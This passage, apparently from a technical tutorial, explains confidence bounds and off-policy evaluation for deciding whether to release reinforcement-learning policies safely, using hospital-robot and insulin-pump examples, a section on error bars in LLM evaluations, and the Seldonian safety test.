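| Bound | What it assumes besides independence | Width at 100 rounds | Rounds for a width of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | known range | 0.12 | 1,660 |
| Empirical Bernstein | known range | 0.17 | 1,250 |
| Anderson | known range, identical distributions | 0.14 | 2,050 |
| Betting (large-sample formula) | known range; independence not needed | 0.07 | 600 |
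| Student's t | normally distributed average | 0.05 | 270 |

The last column shows how many rounds the hospital needs for a 50% chance of releasing the new policy. For an 80% chance, it needs more rounds, 620 with the t bound (the number the sample-size formula gave) and about 2,420 with Hoeffding's.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on one false but reasonable assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed. They defend such algorithms by arguing that every guarantee already assumes a stable environment, and that the error from the normal approximation may be minor compared with the error from that assumption. They add that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa. The argument is reasonable when there are many episodes and no extreme returns, but it is much weaker when a single bad episode can outweigh dozens of good ones.

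### Why the known range matters

Suppose the insulin pump scores each day from 0 to 100, and the new settings run for 100 days with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. The empirical Bernstein bound then has a width of 11.6 points. If the 1,000-point penalty for a hospital admission is restored but no admission occurs in those 100 days, the data are the same. However, returns can now lie anywhere between −1,000 and 100, so the width increases to 98 points. The width of the Hoeffding bound increases from 12 to 135 points. At the same standard deviation, it would take about 16 years without an admission to reduce the empirical Bernstein width to 2 points.

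A simulation by Thomas and colleagues shows how wide these bounds can be. They estimated the expected return of one policy from 100,000 episodes of another, in a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They multiplied each return by an importance weight. The products could in principle exceed a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The true expected return had to lie between 0 and 1, yet Hoeffding's lower bound was −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703. Anderson's bound was much higher, at 0.055, because it depends on the largest value observed, not the largest possible. Thomas and colleagues got 0.154 from a modified empirical Bernstein bound that cuts off the largest values.

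That trick works because ignoring large good values can only lower the average, which keeps a lower bound valid. It doesn't work for large bad values, because ignoring them would raise the average. A lower bound therefore has to allow for the worst possible return, even if nobody has observed it.

Could a better method do without the known range? Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956, in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, that none can. Their argument, applied to a lower bound from 100 episodes, goes like this:

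1. Suppose a method produces a lower bound that is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution of returns with a finite expected value.
2. Take any policy, and imagine a second one that behaves identically except that one episode in 100,000 has a return of −M. This policy's expected return is finite too, so the method must also be correct for it at least 95% of the time.
3. In 100 episodes, the second policy almost never shows the difference. With probability 99.9%, none of its returns is −M, and the data then look exactly like data from the first policy.
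4. M can be any number. If M is ten billion, the second policy's expected return is about −100,000, so the method has to output a bound below −100,000 at least 95% of the time.
5. The method can't tell the two policies apart, so it must also output a bound below −100,000 almost 95% of the time for the first policy, however good that policy is.

The same argument works for every larger M and every rarer disaster. So a method valid for all distributions has to output minus infinity at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless.

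To avoid this conclusion, the user has to reject the first step and rule out some distributions. A known range does this by limiting M. A known upper limit on the standard deviation does it by limiting how far a rare value can move the expected return. If the hospital knew for certain that the robot's σ is at most 0.3, Cantelli's inequality would give a width of 0.13 without any limit on the range. The t bound also rules out the troublesome distributions, but only implicitly, by assuming that the average is normally distributed.

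A lower bound on the expected return requires a known minimum return but not a known maximum. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies returns that have a known minimum and no maximum, and proves that a test based on likelihood ratios is valid for them at every sample size. Betting bounds also work in this setting. In a safety problem, however, the minimum is hard to specify. The best possible day with an insulin pump is easy to define, but whoever computes the bound must also put a number on the worst possible day.

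### Long tails of good returns and long tails of bad ones

Thomas and colleagues tested three bounds on simulated data from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 71. Most values from this distribution are moderate and a few are very large, much like returns after importance weighting. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values, computed 95% lower bounds, and repeated this 100,000 times to count how often each bound exceeded the true mean.

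The distribution-free bound, a modified version of empirical Bernstein, never erred. The user had allowed an error rate of 5%, so this bound was wider than it had to be. The t bound erred less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

The t bound was conservative because the distribution's long tail is on the high side. A lower bound errs when the sample average is much too high. Here, that happens when the sample contains several very large values, which also raise the sample standard deviation. The t bound then subtracts more, which helps offset the high average.

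In safety problems, the long tail of returns is usually on the low side, because most episodes go well and a few go very badly. A sample with too few bad episodes has an average that is too high and a standard deviation that is too low, so the t bound subtracts too little when the average is most inflated.

For example, suppose that a policy's return is 1 with probability 0.99 and −50 otherwise, so its expected return is 0.49. In 61% of samples of 50 episodes, every return is 1. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and the t bound is exactly 1. The basic bootstrap gives the same bound, because every resample consists of ones. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5% is therefore wrong 61% of the time, and each time the policy would pass a safety test with a threshold of 0.9.

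The t bound's error rate falls slowly as the number of episodes grows. With 299 episodes, the chance of seeing no disaster falls to 5%, but a sample with one disaster still gives a bound of 0.55, which is too high, so the error rate is about 20%. With 1,000 episodes, it is about 7%.

The distribution-free bounds avoid this error if the user specifies that returns can be as low as −50. After 50 perfect episodes, Hoeffding's lower bound is −7.8 and the empirical Bernstein bound is −8.0. Both are correct, but neither helps much in determining whether the expected return is above zero.

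### Normal approximations in tests of language models

The same problem affects tests of language models, where an episode is often one question and the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers who report error bars usually compute them using the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are common because hard questions are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues mention one test with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 problems from a mathematics contest.

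In one simulation experiment, models with known success rates, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, took tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Each repetition of the experiment had 80,000 simulated tests. An interval that should contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often on shorter tests. Intervals from the basic bootstrap also contained the true rate less often than they should.

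The normal approximation fails most visibly when a model gets everything right. After 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a different approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. Both put the lower end at about 84%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which keeps its error rate at or below the stated level whatever the true success rate, puts it at 83%, but Bowyer and colleagues consider this method too conservative for general use.

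Questions that come in groups, such as several about the same text, are another problem. The usual remedy is to enlarge the standard error to account for the grouping. In the simulations, this was not enough for small tests. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model of the groups was accurate for tests of all sizes.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough. They add that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. Their argument seems convincing for simple right-or-wrong tests.

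The evidence for the Bayesian interval is weaker than it looks, though, because the main simulations drew success rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. With other distributions, Bowyer and colleagues found the more modest result that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares more methods and adds data from real evaluations. In simulated right-or-wrong tests, the t interval contained the true value 72% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95% throughout. The t interval did better on the real data, at 86% with 15 items and 95% with 100. So for typical tests, the shortfall may disappear at around 100 items rather than "a few hundred".

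But these figures are averages over many settings, and a safety guarantee has to hold for the specific policy being tested. In the worst simulated setting, the t interval contained the true value only 17% of the time. The Wilson interval's worst figure was 91%, which is much more reliable but still approximate. Success rates near 100%, which a safety test is supposed to certify, are especially difficult to bound. A model that behaves safely on 99% of tasks has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tasks in an independent sample, and the normal approximation then gives an interval containing only 100%.

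### Narrower bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has removed much of the excess width of distribution-free bounds. One example is a method that Gaffke proposed in 2005 but couldn't prove valid. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas proved it valid in 2026.

To compute the lower bound, the hospital first adds one imaginary round to its 100 observed rounds. This round has the worst possible return, zero, and represents the bad outcome that the hospital may have missed. The hospital then picks 100 random points between 0 and 1, which divide that interval into 101 pieces, and uses the lengths of the pieces as weights to average the 101 returns. It repeats this random weighting many thousands of times, and the lower bound is the value that 5% of the weighted averages fall below.

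For the robot, the width is about 0.06 at 100 rounds, half of Hoeffding's. The hospital needs about 330 rounds for a width of 0.03, compared with 270 for the t bound. Ming and colleagues prove that in large samples, this valid interval becomes as narrow as the normal approximation. In their simulations, it was the shortest of all the bounded-mean intervals they tried. They also prove that the underlying test isn't the best possible, but the improvements they found don't yet lead to a generally narrower interval.

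If returns are only success or failure, Gaffke's method gives the same result as Clopper–Pearson. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends Gaffke's method for scores that take a few known values, such as 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial progress and 1 for success. Suppose a robot arm fails 3 times, makes partial progress 5 times and succeeds 12 times. Its average score is 0.725, Gaffke's lower bound is about 0.55, and the t lower bound is 0.58.

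For the policy with rare returns of −50, Gaffke's lower bound after 50 perfect episodes is −2.0, much better than Hoeffding's −7.8 but still far below the true expected return of 0.49. Raising the bound above zero would take 152 episodes without a disaster, which this policy achieves only 22% of the time. Fifty perfect episodes are also compatible with a policy that has a disaster in 5% of episodes and an expected return of −1.55, so the remaining width isn't a flaw in the method.

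Researchers have also kept improving the betting bounds because, unlike Gaffke's bound, they don't require independent episodes. *STaR-Bets* (2025) adapts the bets to a fixed, small number of episodes and recalculates the target as betting proceeds. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) show in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* that the STaR-Bets bound stays wider than the normal approximation's even in large samples, and they propose a strategy that closes this gap.

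Their bets depend on how far the capital is from its target and how many episodes remain. For the robot, a one-sided version of the strategy starts with a bet of about 0.69. If the capital is still at its starting value with 25 episodes left, the bet doubles to about 1.38 because the hospital has little time to reach 20. If the capital has reached 10 with 50 episodes left, the bet falls to 0.38. The hospital can reject the claim once the capital reaches 20, so it has no reason to risk more than it needs to get there.

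In simulations with nine distributions, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from STaR-Bets in all sufficiently large samples, and about as narrow as Gaffke's. A randomised version gave narrower intervals than either of those methods. It lowers the final target by a random factor drawn independently of the data, and its intervals remain valid. But two hospitals using it with identical data could reach opposite decisions about the same policy, which would be hard to justify to a patient.

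Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also cover sampling without replacement, where the tester draws from a fixed list and never repeats an item. If a coding benchmark has 500 tasks and an agent attempts a random 250 of them once each, the only uncertainty about its score on the full list comes from the other 250. In large samples, this makes the interval about 30% narrower than the usual formula gives.

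## Judging a new policy from an old policy's episodes

All the bounds so far require episodes of the new policy. Before running that policy at all, the hospital wants to know whether it might deliver urgent medicines late. The hospital already has years of records from the old policy, which often took the same actions the new one would. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's expected return from another policy's episodes. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, and the evaluation policy is the one being assessed.

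*Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) estimates how well a new diabetes treatment policy will work for a person, using only data from when that person followed a previous policy. A simulator would also avoid the risk of trying the new policy on the person, but accurate simulators are hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

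### Importance weights

Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries per round and takes either the lift or the ramp for each one. The old policy chooses by flipping a fair coin, and the new policy takes the lift 90% of the time. A plain average of the old returns estimates the old policy's expected return rather than the new policy's, because the old rounds contain too few lift trips. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to rounds that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

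The probability of a round is a long product. At each step, it includes the probability that the policy takes a certain action and the probability that the hospital responds in a certain way, for instance with a blocked lift. The second kind of probability is the same under both policies, so it cancels when the hospital divides the round's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The result is the importance weight,

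w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, and T is the number of decisions. Each lift trip contributes a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each ramp trip contributes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The hospital doesn't need to know how often the lift is blocked.

The importance-weighted return of a round is w × R, where R is its ordinary return. Its expected value under the old policy is a sum over all possible rounds e:

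Σ Pr_old(e) × [Pr_new(e) / Pr_old(e)] × R(e) = Σ Pr_new(e) × R(e).

The right-hand side is the new policy's expected return. The average of w × R over the old rounds is therefore an unbiased estimate of that return, meaning its errors average to zero over many data sets.

This works only if the old policy sometimes takes each action the new policy would take in the same state. If the old robot never used the ramp to the children's ward, its records can't show what happens there, and the sum leaves out every round with such a trip. A lower bound can still hold if returns are rescaled, as Thomas and colleagues do, so that the worst possible return is zero, because leaving out rounds can then only lower the estimate. But if the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, its records provide no evidence about any other action there.

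The hospital also has to know the old policy's probabilities, and the old choices must not depend on anything missing from the records. Suppose a nurse sent the robot up the ramp whenever she saw a queue at the lift, and nobody recorded the queues. The ramp's on-time rate would then partly reflect how busy the hospital was, and the weights couldn't correct for that.

### How the variance grows with the length of an episode

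For a single delivery, the weight is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability under the old policy. It averages 1, and its mean square is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

The coin flips are independent, so over 20 deliveries the mean squares multiply to 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800. The variance is the mean square minus 1. The largest possible weight, for a round with 20 lift trips, is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000.

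The effective sample size is the number of episodes of the new policy that would give about as good an estimate as the weighted old episodes do (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*). It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is roughly the number of old episodes divided by the mean squared weight. For the robot, 100,000 old rounds have an effective sample size of about five.

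The two policies rarely produce the same kind of round. About 68% of the new policy's rounds would include at least 18 lift trips, but only one in 5,000 of the old policy's rounds does. About 20 of the 100,000 records therefore have to represent about two thirds of the new policy's rounds. The median weight is 0.00004, so most of the other records contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

The table gives the effective sample size of 100,000 old rounds for other new policies and shorter rounds.

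| New policy's chance of taking the lift | 5 deliveries | 10 deliveries | 20 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82,000 | 68,000 | 46,000 |
| 70% | 48,000 | 23,000 | 5,100 |
| 80% | 21,000 | 4,600 | 210 |
| 90% | 8,400 | 710 | 5 |
| 100% | 3,100 | 98 | 0.1 |

Importance sampling works well for short episodes and for new policies that resemble the old one. Jiang and Xie note that companies use it for problems with one decision per episode. They also state that if no single ratio exceeds C, the weight of an episode with T decisions never exceeds Cᵀ. The mean squared weight can't exceed Cᵀ either, because the weights average 1. The number of episodes that guarantees a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to Cᵀ. For 20 decisions, Cᵀ is 2.7 if C is 1.05 and about 127,000 if C is 1.8.

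An effective sample size computed from data can also be much too high. For the robot, 78% of the mean squared weight comes from rounds with 20 lift trips. Under the old policy, these occur about once in a million rounds, so 91% of data sets with 100,000 rounds contain none. From such a data set, the hospital would typically calculate an effective sample size of around 18, when the true figure is 5.

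In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) found the same problem in a simulated family-support programme, where a policy decides in each period whether to make an extra home visit. The exact variance of the weights was 2.8 for 4 decisions, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64, growing by a factor of about 1.43 per decision. When Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, because almost all of the variance came from episodes too rare to appear in the sample.

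With even longer episodes, the calculation can fail. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports values that became too large for the computer's number format and were turned into infinities. Replacing the infinite variances with finite substitutes gave misleading results. According to the paper, the variance by that stage is so large that any conclusion deserves strong scepticism.

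*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) covers the case where the tester runs both policies and uses each one's data to improve the estimate for the other. This reduces the variance when the policies often act alike. In an example with long episodes, however, nearly all the weights shrink to zero, and the method amounts to comparing the two policies' average returns.

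### Lower bounds for the mountain car

The simulation of an underpowered car by Thomas and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how these weights affect a lower bound. Each episode has 20 decisions. The behaviour policy drives the car badly, and the evaluation policy is the behaviour policy with its parameters adjusted in the direction computed by a standard learning method.

Thomas and colleagues calculated the largest possible weight by searching for the state and action with the highest ratio and assuming that this pair could occur at every step. The result was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, which a ratio of about 3 per step is enough to produce. Yet none of the 100,000 observed weighted returns exceeded about 316. The table lists the 95% lower bounds, for comparison with the average of 0.191.

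| Method | Lower bound on the expected return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The last method is the one that Thomas and colleagues developed for this problem. They choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return above c with c. The bound stays valid because this can only lower the average. If every episode has the same threshold, the result is the empirical Bernstein bound with c in place of the largest possible value:

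average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)),

where the average and the sample variance V come from the truncated values.

A high threshold makes the last term large, while a low one removes too much of the average. The best threshold for this data set was about 100, which makes the last term about 0.009 with 95,000 episodes. A threshold of 1,000 would make it 0.09, almost half the average.

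The user can't try many thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest bound, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the episodes. They use the mean and variance from these to predict the bound for each threshold, pick the threshold with the highest prediction, and compute the actual bound from the rest. Unlike Anderson's bound, theirs can combine episodes from several behaviour policies.

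The result is good for such difficult data, but the bound is still 0.037 below the average. If the user had run the evaluation policy itself, even Hoeffding's bound would have been that close to the average after about 1,100 episodes.

In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues chose advertisements for simulated visitors to a large company's website, using a simulator based on real data. Each visit involved 20 decisions, most of which led to no click. The truncated bound was again clearly higher than the others. Thomas and colleagues regard this result as a strong argument for releasing the new policy, though nobody had yet tested it on real visitors.

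All of this depends on rescaling the returns so that the worst possible one is zero. Most weights are close to zero, which pulls a typical estimate towards zero. This makes the estimate too low if zero is the worst return, but too high if every return is negative, as when a policy loses a point for each step. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, found in preliminary experiments that bootstrap bounds were overconfident without rescaling.

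### Estimators with less variance

Several other estimators reduce the variance, usually by accepting some bias or assuming more about the environment.

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the ratios for decisions made up to that point. The route chosen for the twentieth delivery can't affect whether the first arrives on time, so the first delivery's reward needs only the first ratio. The mean squared weight is then 1.64 for the first delivery, 141 for the tenth and 19,800 for the twentieth. The estimate stays unbiased, but the method doesn't help if the whole reward arrives at the end.

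Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. Suppose every episode from the old policy had a return of exactly 0.7. The weighted estimate would be exactly 0.7, while the ordinary estimate would be 0.7 times the average weight, which has a standard error of 0.44 even with 100,000 episodes.

The weighted estimate is biased. With one episode, the weight cancels, leaving that episode's return, which estimates the old policy's value. As data accumulate, the weighted estimate moves towards the new policy's value. Hanna and colleagues argue that this bias is harmless if the user only wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one. If the new policy is worse, the bias pulls the estimate up towards the old policy's value but not beyond it. For thresholds other than the old policy's value, a lower bound based on weighted estimates can be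 too high.

Doubly robust estimators add a learned model that predicts the remaining return. Working backwards from the last step, they compute

V_t = v̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + V_{t+1} − q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where ρ_t is the ratio for one decision, r_t is the reward, v̂ is the model's prediction for the new policy from that state, and q̂ is its prediction after the action taken. The ratios multiply only the model's errors, so a good model leaves them little to magnify. If the ratios are correct and the model comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach and often got mean squared errors that were orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods.

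However, even a perfect model can't predict whether the lift will be blocked today, so the ratios always multiply some error. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, grows exponentially with episode length unless the data record every state that matters.

If the data do record those states, much better methods exist. Jiang and Xie describe an environment with one state and two actions, in which the old policy chooses at random. The delivery robot is similar if each trip leaves the next one unaffected. Suppose 73.75% of lift deliveries and 66.25% of ramp deliveries arrive on time. The new policy's expected return is then

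0.9 × 0.7375 + 0.1 × 0.6625 = 0.73.

The 100,000 old rounds contain about a million deliveries by each route, so the hospital can estimate this number with a standard error of about 0.0004. Importance sampling gets the equivalent of five rounds from the same records, because it compares whole sequences of 20 choices and doesn't use the fact that every delivery starts from the same state.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to more complicated environments. It weights each state by how often the new policy would visit it relative to the old one, instead of multiplying ratios over a whole episode. In Rawat's home-visiting programme, these weights had a variance of 6.3 for 64 decisions, compared with 5.8 billion for whole-episode weights.

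These ratios aren't known in advance, because they depend on how the environment behaves. Errors in estimating them can cause high bias, as Tang and colleagues warn in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019). The state must also contain everything that affects later rewards. If lift trips drain the robot's battery and a low battery causes late deliveries, the calculation above overestimates how well the new policy performs unless the state includes the battery level.

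State-based ratios don't help where data are missing, either. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses them to assess one policy from other policies' records, and notes that estimates can be imprecise if the new policy often visits situations the old one rarely reached.

Liao and colleagues (2021), whose analysis Rawat summarises, used data from a health study in which 37 people could receive activity suggestions up to five times a day for 42 days. Whenever a person was available, the system sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. For a policy that always sends one, the mean squared whole-episode weight over 210 decisions would exceed 10⁴⁶. State-based ratios still gave usable estimates, and sending suggestions only at home or work appeared to raise step counts by about 22% compared with sending none. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero,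 so the benefit remained uncertain.

### Comparing the estimators

Rawat compared seven estimators on the home-visiting programme, using 500 episodes of 64 decisions each and repeating the experiment 500 times. The table gives each estimator's typical error (root mean squared error) as a percentage of the true expected return.

| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 285% |
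| Per-decision importance sampling | 206% |
| Doubly robust | 124% |
| Weighted importance sampling, per decision | 29% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 21% |
| State-distribution ratios | 13% |
| Learned model alone | 3% |

An estimator that always gave zero would have an error of 100%, so the first three estimators did worse than one that uses no data. The learned model did best by far, but the task was easy because it had only five states and two actions, and the model was of the right form.

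In a second experiment, with 16 decisions, Rawat also tried a model of the wrong form. Its estimates were too high by 0.38 on average. The doubly robust estimator had no detectable bias with the same wrong model, but its typical error was 0.78, compared with 0.41 for the wrong model alone. More episodes would shrink the doubly robust estimator's error but not the wrong model's bias. At the usual 1/√n rate, the two methods would be about equally accurate after roughly 2,100 episodes. With 500 episodes, the wrong model would be more accurate on average, but the user wouldn't know whether its estimates were too high or too low.

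Hanna and colleagues use learned models and the bootstrap to compute approximate lower bounds on the new policy's average return. They build a model from each resampled set of old episodes, simulate the new policy in it, and compute the bound from the simulated averages. They argue that exact bounds with importance sampling need too much data for fields such as robotics, so they accept a bound whose 5% error rate is only approximate.

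They tested this method and a weighted doubly robust version on a mountain-car task and on a task where an agent steers around cliffs. Both methods generally came close to the true expected return with less data than bootstrap bounds based on importance sampling alone, and their error rates were around 5% or lower except with extremely few episodes. (To reduce the variance of the weights, Hanna and colleagues held each mountain-car action for four time steps, which left at most 100 decisions per episode.)

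Hanna and colleagues also tested a model on the cliff task that couldn't represent the agent's true motion. The lower bound quickly settled at a value that was too low, and more data didn't help. That error was on the safe side, but a different wrong model could make the bound too high, and a user might then release a dangerous policy. They derived a limit on the model's bias, but it depends on the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound.

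They recommend the doubly robust version when the model's quality is unknown, and exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and enough data are available. The purely model-based version may be the only option if nobody knows the old policy's action probabilities, as with records of doctors' decisions.

### When the best estimate belongs to the wrong policy

Importance sampling is unbiased for a policy chosen without looking at the data. But a learning program usually compares many policies and proposes the one with the highest estimate, which favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. Off-policy estimates also systematically make some kinds of bad policy look better than others.

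*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, illustrates this with a chain of ten states. Moving left earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where each further move right earns 10 points. One policy moves left 99% of the time and earns about 198 points in 200 steps. The other moves right 99% of the time and earns about 1,730.

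The data come from an old policy that moves left or right at random, so both new policies differ from it equally. Yet with 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling gives the worse policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling has lower variance but makes this error about 95% of the time.

The weights explain why. For the left-moving policy, one more left move multiplies an episode's weight by 99, so the weighted estimate is close to the return of the episode with the most left moves. Among 1,000 random episodes, that episode has about 123 left moves and earns at least 123 points. The estimate for the right-moving policy depends on the episode with the most right moves. This episode earns about 77 points from its left moves and usually little more, because reaching the last state takes nine right moves in a row. Anyone looking at the data would see that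 the last state gives 10 points per step, but importance sampling doesn't use this pattern.

Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well in short episodes. In another example by Doroudi and colleagues, episodes are equally likely to have 2 or 80 steps. One policy does well in the short episodes and has an expected return of 1.39, while another does well in the long ones and has an expected return of about 39.6. The median weighted estimates were 1.98 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second. A product of 80 ratios is almost always close to zero, so the long episodes had almost no influence on the estimates. This is a concern for teaching software and chatbots, where a bad policy may produce short episodes by making people leave early.

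A learning program can also find policies that avoid the actions in the data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives the example of a hospital where some patients arrive much sicker than others. Suppose the new policy gives the sickest patients a treatment that none of them received in the records. Their weights are then zero, so the weighted estimate becomes an average over the healthier patients. The policy appears to improve outcomes only because the estimate leaves out the sickest patients.

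In a simple version of this problem, the best possible policy has an expected reward of 0. A policy that avoids every recorded action with a bad or neutral outcome gets an estimated reward of 1, even though its true expected reward may be well below 0.

Liu and colleagues argue that held-out data, the usual remedy for such overfitting, generally aren't enough here. If similar patients in the held-out records received similar treatments, the policy avoids those records too. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive doesn't help with weighted importance sampling either, because the estimate rises by the same constant for every policy.

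Liu and colleagues' method allows only actions that the records contain for the same or a similar state. They tested it on a simulator of brain-tumour growth in which a policy decides each month, for 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy. On the scoring scale, 0 is random treatment and 100 is the best policy found by learning directly in the simulator. Each method had 1,000 training episodes and 1,000 held-out ones, and they repeated the experiment five times.

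Their method produced policies with an average true score of 96, and its held-out estimates were about 1 point too low. A method that maximised the weighted estimate minus a penalty for its variance reached 77, and its held-out estimates were 16 points too high. That overestimate had a standard error of 14 points, so it could be chance. In a version of the simulator with a fuller description of the patient's state, the overestimate was 31 points with a standard error of 13, which is better evidence that it is real.

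Methods that assume a complete description of the state performed badly when the description was incomplete. Two of them produced policies with true scores of 14 and 20. The held-out estimates did not reveal these failures, because they were 81 and 74 points too high. The assumption can also be very useful, since with the fuller description one of the two methods scored 100, compared with 90 for the method of Liu and colleagues.

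Kuzborskij and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. A policy that matches few records has a small effective sample size, so its bound is low even if its estimate is high. In their experiments, which covered only problems with one decision per episode, this method chose better policies than competing methods did. Liu and colleagues add that penalising uncertainty may not be enough if a policy avoids only a small group of patients. Avoiding this group barely changes the variance or the effective sample size, but it can raise the estimate considerably if the group has very poor outcomes.

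## Telling near-optimal settings from slightly unsafe ones

A program that compares many policies tends to pick one whose estimated return is too high, so the user needs to check that policy on data not used to choose it. The check has to detect small differences, because a good policy and an unsafe one can have very similar returns.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, simulated a person whose insulin pump computes the dose before each meal as

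carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF.

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the amount by which one unit lowers blood sugar, in mg/dL. For a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, a blood sugar of 158 and a target of 108, the settings CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, which were close to the best possible for this person, give a dose of 10 units. The settings CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 give 12.1 units, and with them the person often had hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

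Thomas and colleagues simulated 300 days with each pair of settings. Some days had returns below −0.5, while the expected returns of all the settings under consideration lay between roughly −0.2 and −0.1. They note that a small number of days can't reliably show which pair is better, but their experiments suggest that high-confidence guarantees can be practical despite this variation.

### The safety test step by step

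In the version of the safety test that Thomas and colleagues described in 2015, the program does the following:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes into a training set and holds out the rest.
2. It searches the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected score from the held-out episodes, using importance weights if another policy produced them.
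4. It releases the candidate if the bound is at or above the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

While searching, the program predicts whether each policy would pass the test. For a t bound, it calculates this prediction from the average and standard deviation of the training set and the number of held-out episodes. Among the policies predicted to pass, the program chooses the one with the highest estimated return. If none are predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound. Without these predictions, the search would often propose a policy with a high estimated return but too little data to support it.

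In the 2015 version, the score in the test was the return itself, so an unsafe policy was simply one that did worse than the threshold. The 2019 study lets the user define a separate safety score, for instance −1 for a day with hypoglycaemia and 0 for any other day. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

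where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g is positive if that policy breaks the user's constraint. Quasi-Seldonian is their newer name for what the 2015 study called semi-safe, such as an algorithm that uses a t bound.

The user has to recognise a bad day but doesn't need to know which settings cause it. Penalising bad days in the ordinary return doesn't give the same protection. The comparison algorithm in the 2019 study had such a penalty for low blood sugar, yet it often chose settings that made low blood sugar more common, because it picked the settings with the highest estimated return without checking how reliable the estimate was.

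UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a summary of this work for a general audience, gives two possible reasons for the result "No Solution Found". The user may have asked for something impossible, or may have asked for very high confidence while providing too little data. The user can't tell which from the result alone.

### Why the test covers only one candidate

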